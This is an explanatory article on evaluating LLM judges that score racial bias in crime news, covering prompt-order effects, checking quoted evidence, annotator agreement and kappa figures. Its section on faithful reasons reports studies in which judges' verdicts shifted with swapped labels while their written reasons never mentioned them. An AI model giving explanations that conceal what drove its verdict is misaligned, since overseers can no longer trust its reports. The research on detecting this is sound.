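An ordinary correlation can hide a large difference in how people and the judge use the scale. Suppose people give three texts average scores of 2, 2.5 and 3 on a 1–5 scale, and the judge gives them 1, 3 and 5. The correlation is 1 because the two sets of scores are linearly related, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.53. If the researchers count a text as biased when it scores 3 or more, people flag one text and the judge flags two.

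Human scores are especially likely to bunch in the middle when they are averages. If three readers give a text 1, 3 and 5, their average is 3, while a single judge can answer 5. Part of the gap in range then comes from averaging and isn't evidence that the judge exaggerates.

In a study with 47 participants, Staab and colleagues' judge gave chatbot answers bias scores that correlated well with human judgement. This supports using the judge to rank answers by bias, but it is weaker evidence that a 4 from the judge means the same as a 4 from a person. Staab and colleagues also use a fixed cut-off, sorting answers that score 3 or more into types of bias. Anyone who does the same with news should check the cut-off against human labels and publish the spread of human and model scores alongside the correlation.

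### Changing the order and names of the levels

The way a prompt presents the level descriptions can change the scores, even when the descriptions stay the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 5,421 chatbot answers from four collections. Five models graded the answers from 1 to 5, using a description of each level. The standard prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5. Other versions listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. Another added a reference answer labelled as worth 5.

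The table gives the share of scores that differed from the standard prompt on the largest collection, 2,780 answers that people had also rated.

| Judge | Order reversed | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer worth 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
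| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |

Most of the changes were small. When Li, Dou and colleagues reversed the order for GPT-4o, the scores that changed moved by 1.2 points on average. But on a scale from 0 to 2, one point separates no bias from moderate bias.

Adding the reference answer changed the most scores for every model except Qwen3-8B, but it also brought the scores closer to the human ratings than almost any other version did. Reference answers scored 1 to 4 were riskier, because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to repeat the reference's score.

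No order or naming scheme was best for every model. Letters improved DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the reference scores on all four collections. Roman numerals did the same for GPT-4o but mostly hurt DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen models. Li, Dou and colleagues advise against random order, which clearly hurt Qwen3-8B, but in their results for the largest collection, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 with the standard order to 0.595 with a random one.

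*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of order. A judge with a list of levels is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and models tend to pick options from particular places in the list. The study rotated five levels so that each appeared equally often in each place. A judge that ignored order would choose each place 20% of the time. When grading summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite pattern, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each place about equally often.

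When the test was repeated with two, three, five and nine levels, the effect of order was weakest at three or five for five of the six judges. For Gemma-3-27B, it was more than twice as strong with two levels as with three, and more than three times as strong with nine. This is the best experimental argument for a three-level rubric, although it concerns only the effect of order, not whether the scores are right.

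Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging scores over several orders helped the strongly affected judges agree with people, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of ten. This fits with the warning from Li, Dou and colleagues, who used one random order per answer and so could not average across orders. The drawback is that three orders require three times as many calls to the model.

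When Xu and colleagues had judges score several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion to a different place in the list shifted its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A judge that counts racial-bias indicators might likewise find more or fewer slurs depending on where slurs appear in the list of indicators.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one for each end of the scale, weakened the effect of order by about a third, more than any other change to the prompt. For the crime-news rubric, these would be a clean paragraph with a score of 0 and an openly prejudiced one with a score of 2. They would help little with the bicycle and knife sentences, which need examples near the borders between scores. But Li, Dou and colleagues began their study after noticing that adding one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt for grading a financial adviser chatbot shifted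 the scores of unrelated answers. Researchers who add border examples should therefore score all their human-labelled paragraphs again, including the clear cases.

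## Do quoted evidence and written reasons make a score more trustworthy?

An editor who receives only a score of 1 can't tell which sentence led to it. If the judge also quotes the sentence and gives a reason, the editor can read both in a few seconds and decide whether to agree. A program can do part of the checking too, for example by flagging any score of 1 without a quotation as suspect.

### Checking the quotations

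A program can check the quotations for a whole archive like this:

1. Save the exact paragraph that goes to the model.
2. In both the paragraph and the quotation, turn curly quotation marks into straight ones and reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space.
3. Set aside every answer that has a score of 1 or 2 but no quotation, and every answer that has a score of 0 but quotes something anyway.
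4. Search for each remaining quotation in its paragraph. If it is there, save its position so that a reader can see it in context.
5. If it isn't there, set the answer aside and count it.
6. Give a person the answers set aside, plus a random sample of those that passed.

Step 3 has to come before step 4. In most programming languages a search for an empty piece of text always succeeds, so a program that skipped step 3 would mark a score with no evidence as verified.

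When a search can't find the model's quotation in the article, the model may have altered a real sentence rather than made one up. It may have corrected a typo, or replaced "they" with "the Somali families". Correcting the typo is harmless, but the second change makes the model's guess about who "they" are look like the newspaper's own words. A looser search that tolerates a few different letters would accept the corrected typo, but it could also accept a quotation that has lost the word "not". It is safer to have a person check the quotations that almost match.

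Researchers also have to decide how much text the judge should quote. Kuo and colleagues ask for full sentences. *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a study of hate speech in Persian, instead had human annotators select the shortest span that directly supports the label. In the invented sentence "Police arrested two men on Tuesday, the latest in a wave of Roma crime, and a court will hear the case in May", that span would be "the latest in a wave of Roma crime". This separates the biased phrase from the neutral reporting around it. But short spans lose context. If a mayor spoke those words and the reporter went on to refute them, the span alone would make the newspaper look biased. Saving the span's position in the article solves this because readers can then check the surrounding text.

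The program checks only that the quoted words appear in the paragraph. A judge could give the Roma paragraph a 2 and quote "Police arrested two men on Tuesday", and the program would pass it. Only a reader would notice that the quotation doesn't support the score. Kuo and colleagues' comparison of their six models reports figures only for the scores, so a model could do well in it while quoting the wrong sentences.

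Quotations are also much better at exposing false alarms than misses. Suppose 40 of 1,000 paragraphs are biased by the human standard, and the judge flags 30, 24 of them correctly. Someone who reads the 30 quotations can find all six false alarms in a few minutes. The 16 missed paragraphs are among the 970 with a score of 0, which have no quotations. A random sample of 200 of those 970 would contain about three of the missed paragraphs.

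Omissions cause a different problem because there may be no biased sentence to quote, as in the report that quotes three shopkeepers and nobody from the Roma camp. A judge that must quote something may pick an unbiased sentence, but if it quotes nothing, it will fail step 3 even though its score is reasonable. A separate field for what is missing would distinguish these cases from scores that have no support.

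### Comparing the judge's passages with people's

Researchers can check whether the judge quotes the right passages by asking people to mark the biased passages in the same articles and comparing their selections with the judge's quotes.

F1 suits this comparison because it combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's marks that people also made, and recall is the share of people's marks that the judge found. If people mark ten passages and the judge marks eight, six of which people also marked, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.67 here. F1 is the same whichever side is treated as correct, so it can also compare two groups of people.

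*From Triage to Impact* reports F1 for labels but not for the passages quoted as evidence. F1 was 0.75 between two people who independently labelled the tactics in hateful Persian texts, and 0.90 between human labels and an LLM's. Annotators can agree on a label but quote different words to support it, so researchers need to compare the passages as well.

A high F1 can also come from chance. If two annotators each flagged 70 of 100 sentences at random, they would both flag about 49, and their F1 would be about 0.70. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be about 0. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the text each annotator flagged.

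Recall can be low even when the model detects the bias, because the rubric may include an instruction to answer 0 when in doubt. Running the same articles without that instruction would show how much it affects recall.

Such a rule protects newspapers from false accusations, but it also makes doubtful cases indistinguishable from clean ones. An "unsure" option would let researchers count the doubtful cases and pass them to a person.

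### Reasons before or after the score

The crime-news prompt puts the score before the reasons, so the model may write the reasons only to justify a score it has already given. Putting the score last takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it makes scores more accurate is mixed.

Early results favoured asking for reasons before the score. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) had models rate conversations in both orders, and putting the analysis first gave better results on 85% of the metrics. When the rating came first, it did not always fit the reasons that followed. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) found that some models' scores changed with the order even when their written reasons were similar.

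*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges give a verdict without reasons. Their judgments became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly. The study measured whether judges agreed with themselves, so a judge could score well and still be wrong.

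Other experiments found less benefit. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that reasoning before the verdict added little once the criteria were clear. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) found that an essay-grading model, which learned from a larger "teacher" model, produced more accurate scores and better explanations when it gave the score first. That model was trained specifically for this task, so the result may not apply to a general model that only gets a prompt.

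The quality of the rubric may explain some of the disagreement. *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026) tested a model that graded teaching questions for depth and for openness (whether a question allows several plausible answers). With a vague rubric, reasoning before scoring helped a lot with depth but only a little with openness. After the researchers rewrote the rubric, reasoning helped a lot with openness, where agreement with people reached 94.5%, and added nothing for depth, where agreement was already 95.0%. Reasoning first therefore seems most useful when the rule is clear but applying it still takes judgement. Deciding whether a sentence stereotypes an ethnic group is probably this kind of task, provided the rubric states whether religion counts, since a model can't work out by reasoning what the researchers meant to include.

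The closest evidence from news concerns framing, the aspect of an issue that an article emphasises. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) had the small open model Llama3-8B choose among 14 frames, such as "economic" or "crime and punishment", for American news texts about immigration. A structured prompt had the model summarise the text, name at least two possible frames and compare them before choosing one. On 700 texts spread evenly over the frames, its choice matched the human label 36% of the time, compared with 28% when it answered directly, with or without five worked examples. On 700 texts with the natural mix of frames, the gain almost disappeared, with 42% matching under the structured prompt, compared with 40% for direct answers without examples and 41% with them. The experiment didn't test reasons written after the choice, so it can't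 show whether the order matters.

Researchers who move the score to the end of an existing prompt should check whether the number of flagged paragraphs changes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models that reason before they answer. When the models marked answers to questions as right or wrong, changes to the prompt rarely affected their accuracy but did affect their leniency. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points. If the prompt for a racial-bias judge changed between years, a similar drop in leniency could make a newspaper look more biased even if its reporting had stayed the same.

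### Does the reason describe what drove the score?

A reason is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. A sensible reason can still be unfaithful. Suppose a model gives a paragraph a 1 and cites its "alarming tone", but gives the same paragraph a 0 when the suspect's name is changed from Mohammed to Peter. The tone was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference in scores.

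In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used this kind of swap on six models. Each model saw two answers to a question, chose the better one and gave a short reason. The researchers attached made-up labels to the answers, for example that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. They measured how much the swap changed the models' choices and how often the reasons mentioned the label. The table shows some of the results for 100 pairs of answers to factual questions.

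| Label | Judge | Net shift in choices (percentage points) | Reasons that mention the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old or new answer | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| Old or new answer | Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% |
| Old or new answer | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| Black or white author | GPT-4o | −1 | 0% |
| Black or white author | Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 25% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46% |

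The first row is worrying because reading GPT-4o's reasons would not have revealed its bias. It chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled as new, but its reasons never mentioned the date. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with similar labels, also found that judges rarely acknowledged them.

The last two rows show the opposite failure. The author's race often came up in Gemma's and Qwen's reasons, although swapping the labels barely changed their choices overall. These are net shifts, so changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Still, a mention of race in a reason is weak evidence that race affected the verdict. The models are fairly old, and they were comparing answers, not looking for bias in news.

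One remedy is to make the judge record its evidence before it can form a preference. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) had five small open models compare pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, but the labels said that one came from an LLM and the other from an older kind of program. The researchers first showed the labels the wrong way round and then corrected them. Judges that gave a verdict followed by an explanation changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries had not changed. In the evidence-first version, the judge wrote notes with quotations, which it could not edit afterwards, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. This reduced the rate to between 5% and 22%.

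A third version was supposed to have the judge assess four criteria, such as accuracy and fluency, before deciding. It barely reduced the changes, and it did worst when the researchers padded one of the summaries with redundant text. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that criteria without locked evidence leave room for rationalisation. But the prompt they print for this version has the model give its verdict before its explanation, as in the direct version. The poor result may therefore be weak evidence about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. The study also has no confidence intervals and did not test whether locking the evidence brought the verdicts closer to human ones.

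For racial bias in news, the evidence-first method would take two calls. In the first, the model copies every sentence that mentions or hints at a racial, ethnic or religious group and notes what the sentence claims about that group. Asking for mentions is better than asking for biased sentences, which encourages the model to find some. In the second call, the model gets these notes and the rubric and gives the score. The crime-news archive would need up to 1.1 million calls per model, but the second call can be skipped when the first finds no mention of a group. The drawback is that a sentence missed in the first call can't affect the score.

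Newer models that reason before answering still have this problem. Tapwal and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and others (2025) in which the models' written reasoning seldom showed that a hint had influenced their answer.

Explanations can still carry some information about a model's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answers to related questions. When GPT-4.1 made predictions using GPT-3.5's explanations, its accuracy rose by 11 to 14 percentage points on three sets of questions written by language models. Most of the gain came from GPT-4.1 attempting a prediction more often. On the questions it did attempt, its accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points. If human readers respond in the same way, explanations would mainly make them more willing to guess, and only slightly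 more accurate when they do.

### What reasons do to the people who read them

Alonso del Barrio and colleagues also tested how people respond to a model's reasons. Ten people, mostly graduate students, read ten of the immigration texts, each about 250 words long. For each text, they chose a frame and gave the sentences that supported it. The survey locked their answer before showing them the frame Llama3-8B had chosen and its reasoning. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the arguments made sense and, if their own choice was different, whether they would change it.

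The study reports an average rating of 4.1 for the arguments, although the mean of the averages it lists for the ten texts is 3.92. Either way, people mostly found the reasoning sensible, including in some cases where they disagreed with the conclusion. For one text, all ten people had chosen a different frame from the model's, but they still gave its arguments an average of 3.6. The fact that a reader finds a reason sensible is therefore poor evidence that the label is right.

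The arguments were also somewhat persuasive. Readers had chosen a different frame from the model's in 64 of the 100 cases, and in those cases their average willingness to switch was 2.9, close to "maybe". Willingness varied a great deal between texts. The seven readers who disagreed with the model about one text averaged 4.0, or "probably yes". The three who disagreed about another averaged 1.3, even though all ten readers together had given the arguments a 4.1.

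A model's written reason can be useful without being decisive. For an article about a GPS device to help migrants cross safely into the United States, the model chose the legal frame, citing the device's possible role in unlawful crossings. One reader kept to a moral frame because the main concern was saving lives. Another had also seen a moral issue at first, but reconsidered after the model's explanation drew attention to the legal consequences of handing out such devices.

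With so few readers and texts, the experiment can't give a reliable rate of persuasion. It also doesn't show whether the readers who would switch were correcting a mistake or giving in to a fluent argument. Immigration stories can often support several frames, so there may be no correct answer. Many borderline cases of racial bias may not have one either, and a confidently worded reason could push a hesitant reader from 0 to 1.

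The order of the survey is worth copying when people check an LLM judge. If readers first give their own score and the program locks it, researchers can then show them the quotation and the reason and count how many scores would change, and in which direction. Researchers can't tell whether readers were persuaded by the model or would have agreed with it anyway when readers see its answer first, as Kuo and colleagues' evaluators apparently did.

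## How far do people agree on what is racially biased?

Readers who score a paragraph before seeing any model's answer often disagree. If one reader gives it a 0 and another gives it a 1, a model can match only one of them. Researchers therefore need to know how much people agree with each other before they can interpret how much a model agrees with them.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders read the same 100 paragraphs of crime news and flag the racially biased ones. Each flags 10, and they have 5 in common.

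| | Coder B flags | Coder B passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They match on 90 paragraphs, an exact-match rate of 90%. Most of that comes from both coders passing nearly everything. If each had flagged 10 paragraphs at random, they would both flag a given paragraph 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone would produce an 82% match. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the coders closed:

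kappa = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If each coder had flagged half of the paragraphs, they would agree on 50% by chance, and the same 90% match rate would give a kappa of 0.80. So kappa is more informative than the match rate when biased paragraphs are rare, but kappas are hard to compare between collections with different shares of biased paragraphs.

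Under a common convention, which the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 is "moderate" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial". These labels can make agreement sound better than it is. The two coders' agreement was moderate, but they both flagged only 5 of the 15 paragraphs that at least one of them flagged.

In its basic form, kappa compares two raters and treats all mismatches alike. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

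alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement comes from comparing pairs of ratings of the same paragraph, so paragraphs can have different numbers of readers, and a missing rating only removes a few pairs. The expected disagreement comes from comparing pairs drawn at random from all the ratings. For the two coders, the observed disagreement is 0.10 and the expected disagreement is 0.181, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

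The two measures can differ more on a scale such as 0 to 2, because alpha lets researchers decide how much each mismatch counts. If they treat the levels as ordinary numbers, they square the difference, so a 0 against a 2 counts four times as much as a 0 against a 1. This again assumes that the steps are equal. An ordinal version of alpha uses only the order of the levels and how often raters chose each one.

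### How much people agree about news and racist language

Most of the agreement figures for news concern kinds of bias other than racial bias. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) had 749 online workers rate 10,502 American political articles. Two workers read each article and rated how positive or negative it was towards each of the two main parties. Only one of the two saw which outlet had published it. Their labels matched 81% of the time.

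The 81% agreement is not corrected for chance, and most of the articles were neutral. In the *New York Times*, for example, about 70% of descriptive articles were rated neutral, 20% left-leaning and 10% right-leaning. Two workers who chose among those three labels at random, in those proportions, would agree 54% of the time, so 81% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.59. This estimate is rough because the workers used five-point scales.

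People also disagree on questions that look much easier. Asked whether a news article was about a US political issue, two workers gave the same answer for only 77% of 1,005 articles. Budak and colleagues point out that some of these cases are debatable, such as a story about the president's holiday plans. They tested a simple classifier on this question, and it was right on 87% of the articles with an agreed label, but on 78% of all the articles when they picked one of the two labels at random as the correct answer. Leaving out disputed cases will make an LLM judge look better in the same way.

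Agreement on biased wording is lower. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) compared crowd workers with eight trained students on the same 1,700 news sentences about controversial topics. Both groups judged whether the word choice made each sentence biased in any direction, not only against a racial group. Alpha was 0.21 for the crowd workers and 0.39 for the students. Agreement was about zero in two earlier collections of news sentences.

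The students had detailed guidelines, and for their first three weeks they met weekly to discuss their labels. They handed in their work before each meeting so that they couldn't copy one another, and then had to explain their choices. By majority vote, they labelled 44% of the sentences as biased, compared with 60% for the crowd workers. Even so, an alpha of 0.39 means the students still disagreed a great deal.

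For racist language, one of the closest figures comes from *A Dictionary-based Approach to Racism Detection in Dutch Social Media* (2016), in which three annotators labelled social media comments with an average kappa of 0.54. Much of the disagreement arose because one annotator consistently tagged ideological statements about immigration as racist and the other two did not. For example, he tagged a comment that rejected the EU and the UN as "against our people" (in translation). This is a dispute about what racism includes, so more careful reading would not have settled it.

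Kuo and colleagues collected scores from five readers for each crime-news paragraph they checked. These scores could have supplied the missing figure for agreement on racial bias in news, but they don't report how far the readers agreed.

### What agreement after discussion means

In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) show how much discussion can raise agreement. Two of the researchers labelled 100 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic for the presence of seven frames they had defined together. In the first round, their labels matched 86% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.57. After they discussed their disagreements and labelled again, their labels matched 95% of the time and kappa was 0.84.

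One frame covered racial inequalities in infection and treatment and the argument over whether the name "monkeypox" was racially stigmatising. Kappa rose from 0.74 to 0.90 for this frame and from 0.39 to 0.71 for the frame on international relations. Recognising whether an article raises the topic of the race frame is easier than deciding whether it treats a racial group unfairly, so a kappa of 0.90 is an optimistic target for coders of racial bias.

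The rise could mean that the discussion exposed vague rules and the coders now understood them in the same way, or that one coder gave in to the other. The coders were the study's first and third authors, and the first author's labels became the standard for testing the language models. Kunjar and colleagues see the discussion as a way to build a shared understanding of abstract concepts, which is reasonable, but kappa between the same two people would rise in either case.

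Researchers can count how many labels each coder changed, since a coder who made nearly all of the changes may have been deferring to the other. They can also ask a third person who missed the discussion to label new articles using the revised codebook. If agreement stays near 0.84, the written rules are clear enough for other people to use. If it falls back towards 0.57, the first two coders had probably agreed on particular cases or reached an understanding that they didn't write into the codebook. This second check matters more for an LLM judge, which gets the rubric but not the coders' discussion.

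Coders can also agree more because their task is narrower. Coders in the mpox study were told to mark only explicit frames and ignore inferred connotations. For racial bias, such a rule would remove many of the hard cases. Two coders who flagged only slurs would agree almost perfectly, but neither would flag the Eastfield paragraph, which blames Somali families for burglaries without using offensive words.

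### How readers' beliefs and race affect their labels

Readers disagree partly because they already hold different beliefs about racism. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how racist they found 15 social media posts, five of which were anti-Black without using slurs. One of the five read, "Where is white history month? Why can't I have white pride day?" The participants then answered questions about their identity and attitudes. The table shows how their answers were related to their average racism rating for the five posts.

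| Characteristic of the reader | Correlation with racism rating |
| --- | --- |
| Denies racial inequality or resents minorities | −0.57 |
| Believes that hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Believes that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
| Is conservative rather than liberal | −0.44 |
| Is Black rather than white | No significant association |

A correlation of −0.57 is large for this kind of research. It means that the first attitude accounts for about a third (0.57²) of the variation in readers' average ratings. Black participants found the posts slightly more *offensive* than white participants did, with an average rating of 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.59. But readers' views on racial inequality predicted their ratings much better than their race did.

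A second experiment by Sap and colleagues was closer to ordinary labelling work. In it, 173 participants rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Participants who scored high on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but conservatism was no longer significantly associated with the ratings. This experiment was less able to detect such links because it had fewer participants than the first and measured each attitude with a single question.

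Later work also found that race is a poor guide to an individual's judgement. Martinez (2024), in *Analytic Racecraft*, collected racism ratings of anti-immigrant tweets from 1,211 people in three studies. Participants within each racial category disagreed far more than they agreed, even where the categories had different average ratings. Dolan (2025), in *Is psychology getting race wrong?*, reports that white participants gave lower ratings on average than Black and Latino participants. People in all groups tended to agree that more aggressive tweets were more racist. Their disagreements were partly related to politics and beliefs about why racial inequality exists.

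Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement in these studies. Each person rated every tweet three times, and in the first study Martinez excluded people whose ratings were inconsistent, leaving 306 of 368 participants. Those who remained were mostly consistent in how they rated each tweet, but they still disagreed with one another. Many also ranked the tweets in different orders, so the disagreement wasn't only due to some people using higher numbers.

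Race may still affect which wording people react to. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed 44,813 ratings of social media comments and found that some cues in the text were related differently to hate-speech ratings for white annotators than for others. These are patterns across many ratings and don't describe a fixed trait of any group.

All of this evidence comes from social media posts, which are usually blunter than news. Readers' politics may also matter less when the question is more descriptive. In the study by Budak and colleagues, workers' ratings of party slant were uncorrelated with their own political affiliation. The workers had passed a test of political knowledge, and they only had to judge whether an article was positive or negative towards a party. Readers who judge whether an article is racist also have to decide what they consider morally unacceptable.

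### What a majority vote of five hides

If five out of five readers call one paragraph biased and three out of five call another biased, both get the label "biased", and missing either one counts as the same error for a judge.

A majority label is much less stable when readers are closely divided. If 60% of all suitable readers would call a paragraph biased, a random panel of five would have a majority for "biased" only 68% of the time, and two such panels would give the paragraph different labels 43% of the time. If 95% of readers would call it biased, nearly every panel would label it biased. When a model is tested on many closely divided paragraphs, its score therefore depends partly on which five people were on the panel.

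A majority label hides more disagreement when the scale has three levels. Scores of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 produce the label 1, and so do scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, though the two dissenters saw no bias in the first case and open prejudice in the second. Scores can also split 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, which leaves no majority. Kuo and colleagues don't give a rule for such ties.

Members of small groups are easily outvoted when a panel decides by majority. In the study by Sap and colleagues, 13% of the 641 participants were Black. If the same share of readers belong to the group that a paragraph is about, half of all random panels of five will have no member of that group, and only about 2% will have three or more. A reader who recognises a local code word for Roma people can be outvoted by four readers who have never heard it.

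Dissenters are not always right. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that only some disagreement comes from people who are better informed or have a particular stake in the question. It proposes a model that identifies the group a statement targets and predicts how members of that group would rate it. Researchers can then re-examine cases where this prediction conflicts with the majority. But the results from Martinez show the danger of predicting one answer for a whole group, whose members may disagree widely.

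### Training readers or keeping their disagreement

One response to disagreement is to train coders until they apply the same definition. The argument for training is that a newspaper accused of bias should be able to find out what standard it broke, and other researchers should be able to apply that standard and get similar results. Untrained readers may each be using a different definition. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021), the lead researcher on BABE concludes that crowd workers struggle with the concept of media bias even when they have detailed instructions. Training doesn't always remove disagreement, however. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns the moderation of reclaimed language, cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, although both groups had been trained.

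Training annotators is expensive, and it can build the trainers' own views into the labels. The BABE labels cost about €10,000 for 3,700 sentences. The annotators were all master's students with high grades. Spinde and colleagues required them to be able to explain their choices, and discarded one annotator's labels under this rule. The rule protects against careless work, but it also favours people who can defend their reactions in academic terms.

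The other response is to keep every rating and treat disagreement as part of the result. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, summarises the case for this. In earlier research on whether one sentence follows from another, disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, so it couldn't all be noise. An editor may also want to know if 40% of readers see prejudice in a headline, even though most don't.

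But the range of opinions also depends on who takes part. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people in Germany labelled anti-immigrant TikTok comments. Five were white and one was Asian, and the researchers had not screened for political orientation, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Keeping all six ratings would preserve the disagreement within this group but wouldn't show what other people in Germany think. Kuo and colleagues recruited readers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and don't describe the readers' race or politics, so it is unclear whose judgement the labels represent.

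Trained coders are well suited to questions that are largely a matter of applying a rule, such as whether a report mentions a suspect's ethnicity without a reason. They are less suitable for judging whether readers would find a headline racist, because training people towards one answer would remove the differences in opinion that the researchers want to measure. In both cases, publishing the individual ratings takes almost no effort and lets others separate unanimous 5–0 labels from those decided 3–2.

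Researchers can also use the spread of annotators' labels to test a judge. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes evaluations that compare the share of annotators a judge predicts for each label with the actual share, for example with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences. Suppose three of five readers call a paragraph biased. A judge that estimates 90% of readers would do so has a distance of |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6, while a judge that estimates 65% has a distance of 0.1. Both judges would count as correct if they were scored against the majority label.

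## How well do the model's scores match human judgement?

Most researchers still test a judge against the majority label. By that standard, the six models that Kuo and colleagues tried on American crime news did well, and the best matched the majority score of five readers on 92.5% of paragraphs.

| Model | Exact-match rate | Cohen's kappa | Match expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 0.721 | 73% |
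| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% | 0.664 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 0.641 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.3% | 0.702 | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.4% | 0.629 | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.0% | 0.535 | 70% |

The chance match in the last column is calculated from the other two columns as (exact match − kappa) / (1 − kappa), and is not in the original results. For GPT-4o mini, that is (0.925 − 0.721) / (1 − 0.721) = 0.73. The chance match is high because everyone gives most paragraphs a 0.

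Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini gave the same score as people equally often, but Llama's kappa is lower because more of its agreement would be expected by chance. If both models scored the same paragraphs, this means that Llama gave more zeros. The invented counts below show how equal agreement can hide a difference in skill. They combine levels 1 and 2 and assume that people labelled 150 of 1,000 paragraphs as biased.

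| | Judge A | Judge B | A judge that always answers 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased paragraphs found, out of 150 | 122 | 90 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 850 | 47 | 15 | 0 |
| Exact-match rate | 92.5% | 92.5% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0 |

Judge A reproduces GPT-4o mini's published figures and Judge B reproduces Llama's. Each makes 75 mistakes, but A misses 28 biased paragraphs and B misses 60. An editor who wants to catch biased wording before publication would prefer A. A campaign group planning to accuse a newspaper publicly might prefer B, because 86% of its flags are right, compared with 72% of A's. The judge that always answers 0 is useless, yet its exact-match rate is only one point below that of Llama 3.2 3B.

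Kuo and colleagues also report an F2 score, which is like F1 but gives more weight to finding every biased paragraph. Calculated for biased paragraphs alone, F2 would separate these two judges well, with scores of 0.79 and 0.64. But the published F2 column repeats the exact-match rate, which is 0.925 for both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Pooling all three levels before calculating F2 produces this result. Every wrong score then counts once as a false alarm for the level the model chose and once as a miss for the level people chose, so precision, recall and every F score equal the exact-match rate. The published column therefore doesn't show how many biased paragraphs a model found.

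Kuo and colleagues don't give the size or makeup of the sample that people checked, but its minimum size can be estimated from the published figures. GPT-4o's exact-match rate is 0.05 percentage points above Gemini 1.5 Flash's. If both models scored the same paragraphs, their exact-match counts differ by at least one, so the sample had roughly 2,000 paragraphs or more. In a sample of 2,000, the top model would have only three or four more exact matches than the fourth. GPT-4o mini's lead on exact match is therefore negligible, though its lead over GPT-4o on kappa is not.

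The kappas also suggest that people labelled about 12% to 16% of the sample as biased, with levels 1 and 2 combined. In the full archive, the share of paragraphs with biased language averages about 2% across the American states. The sample must have contained a much higher share of biased paragraphs than a random draw would, so the 92.5% doesn't carry over directly to the archive.

### What the readers saw before they scored

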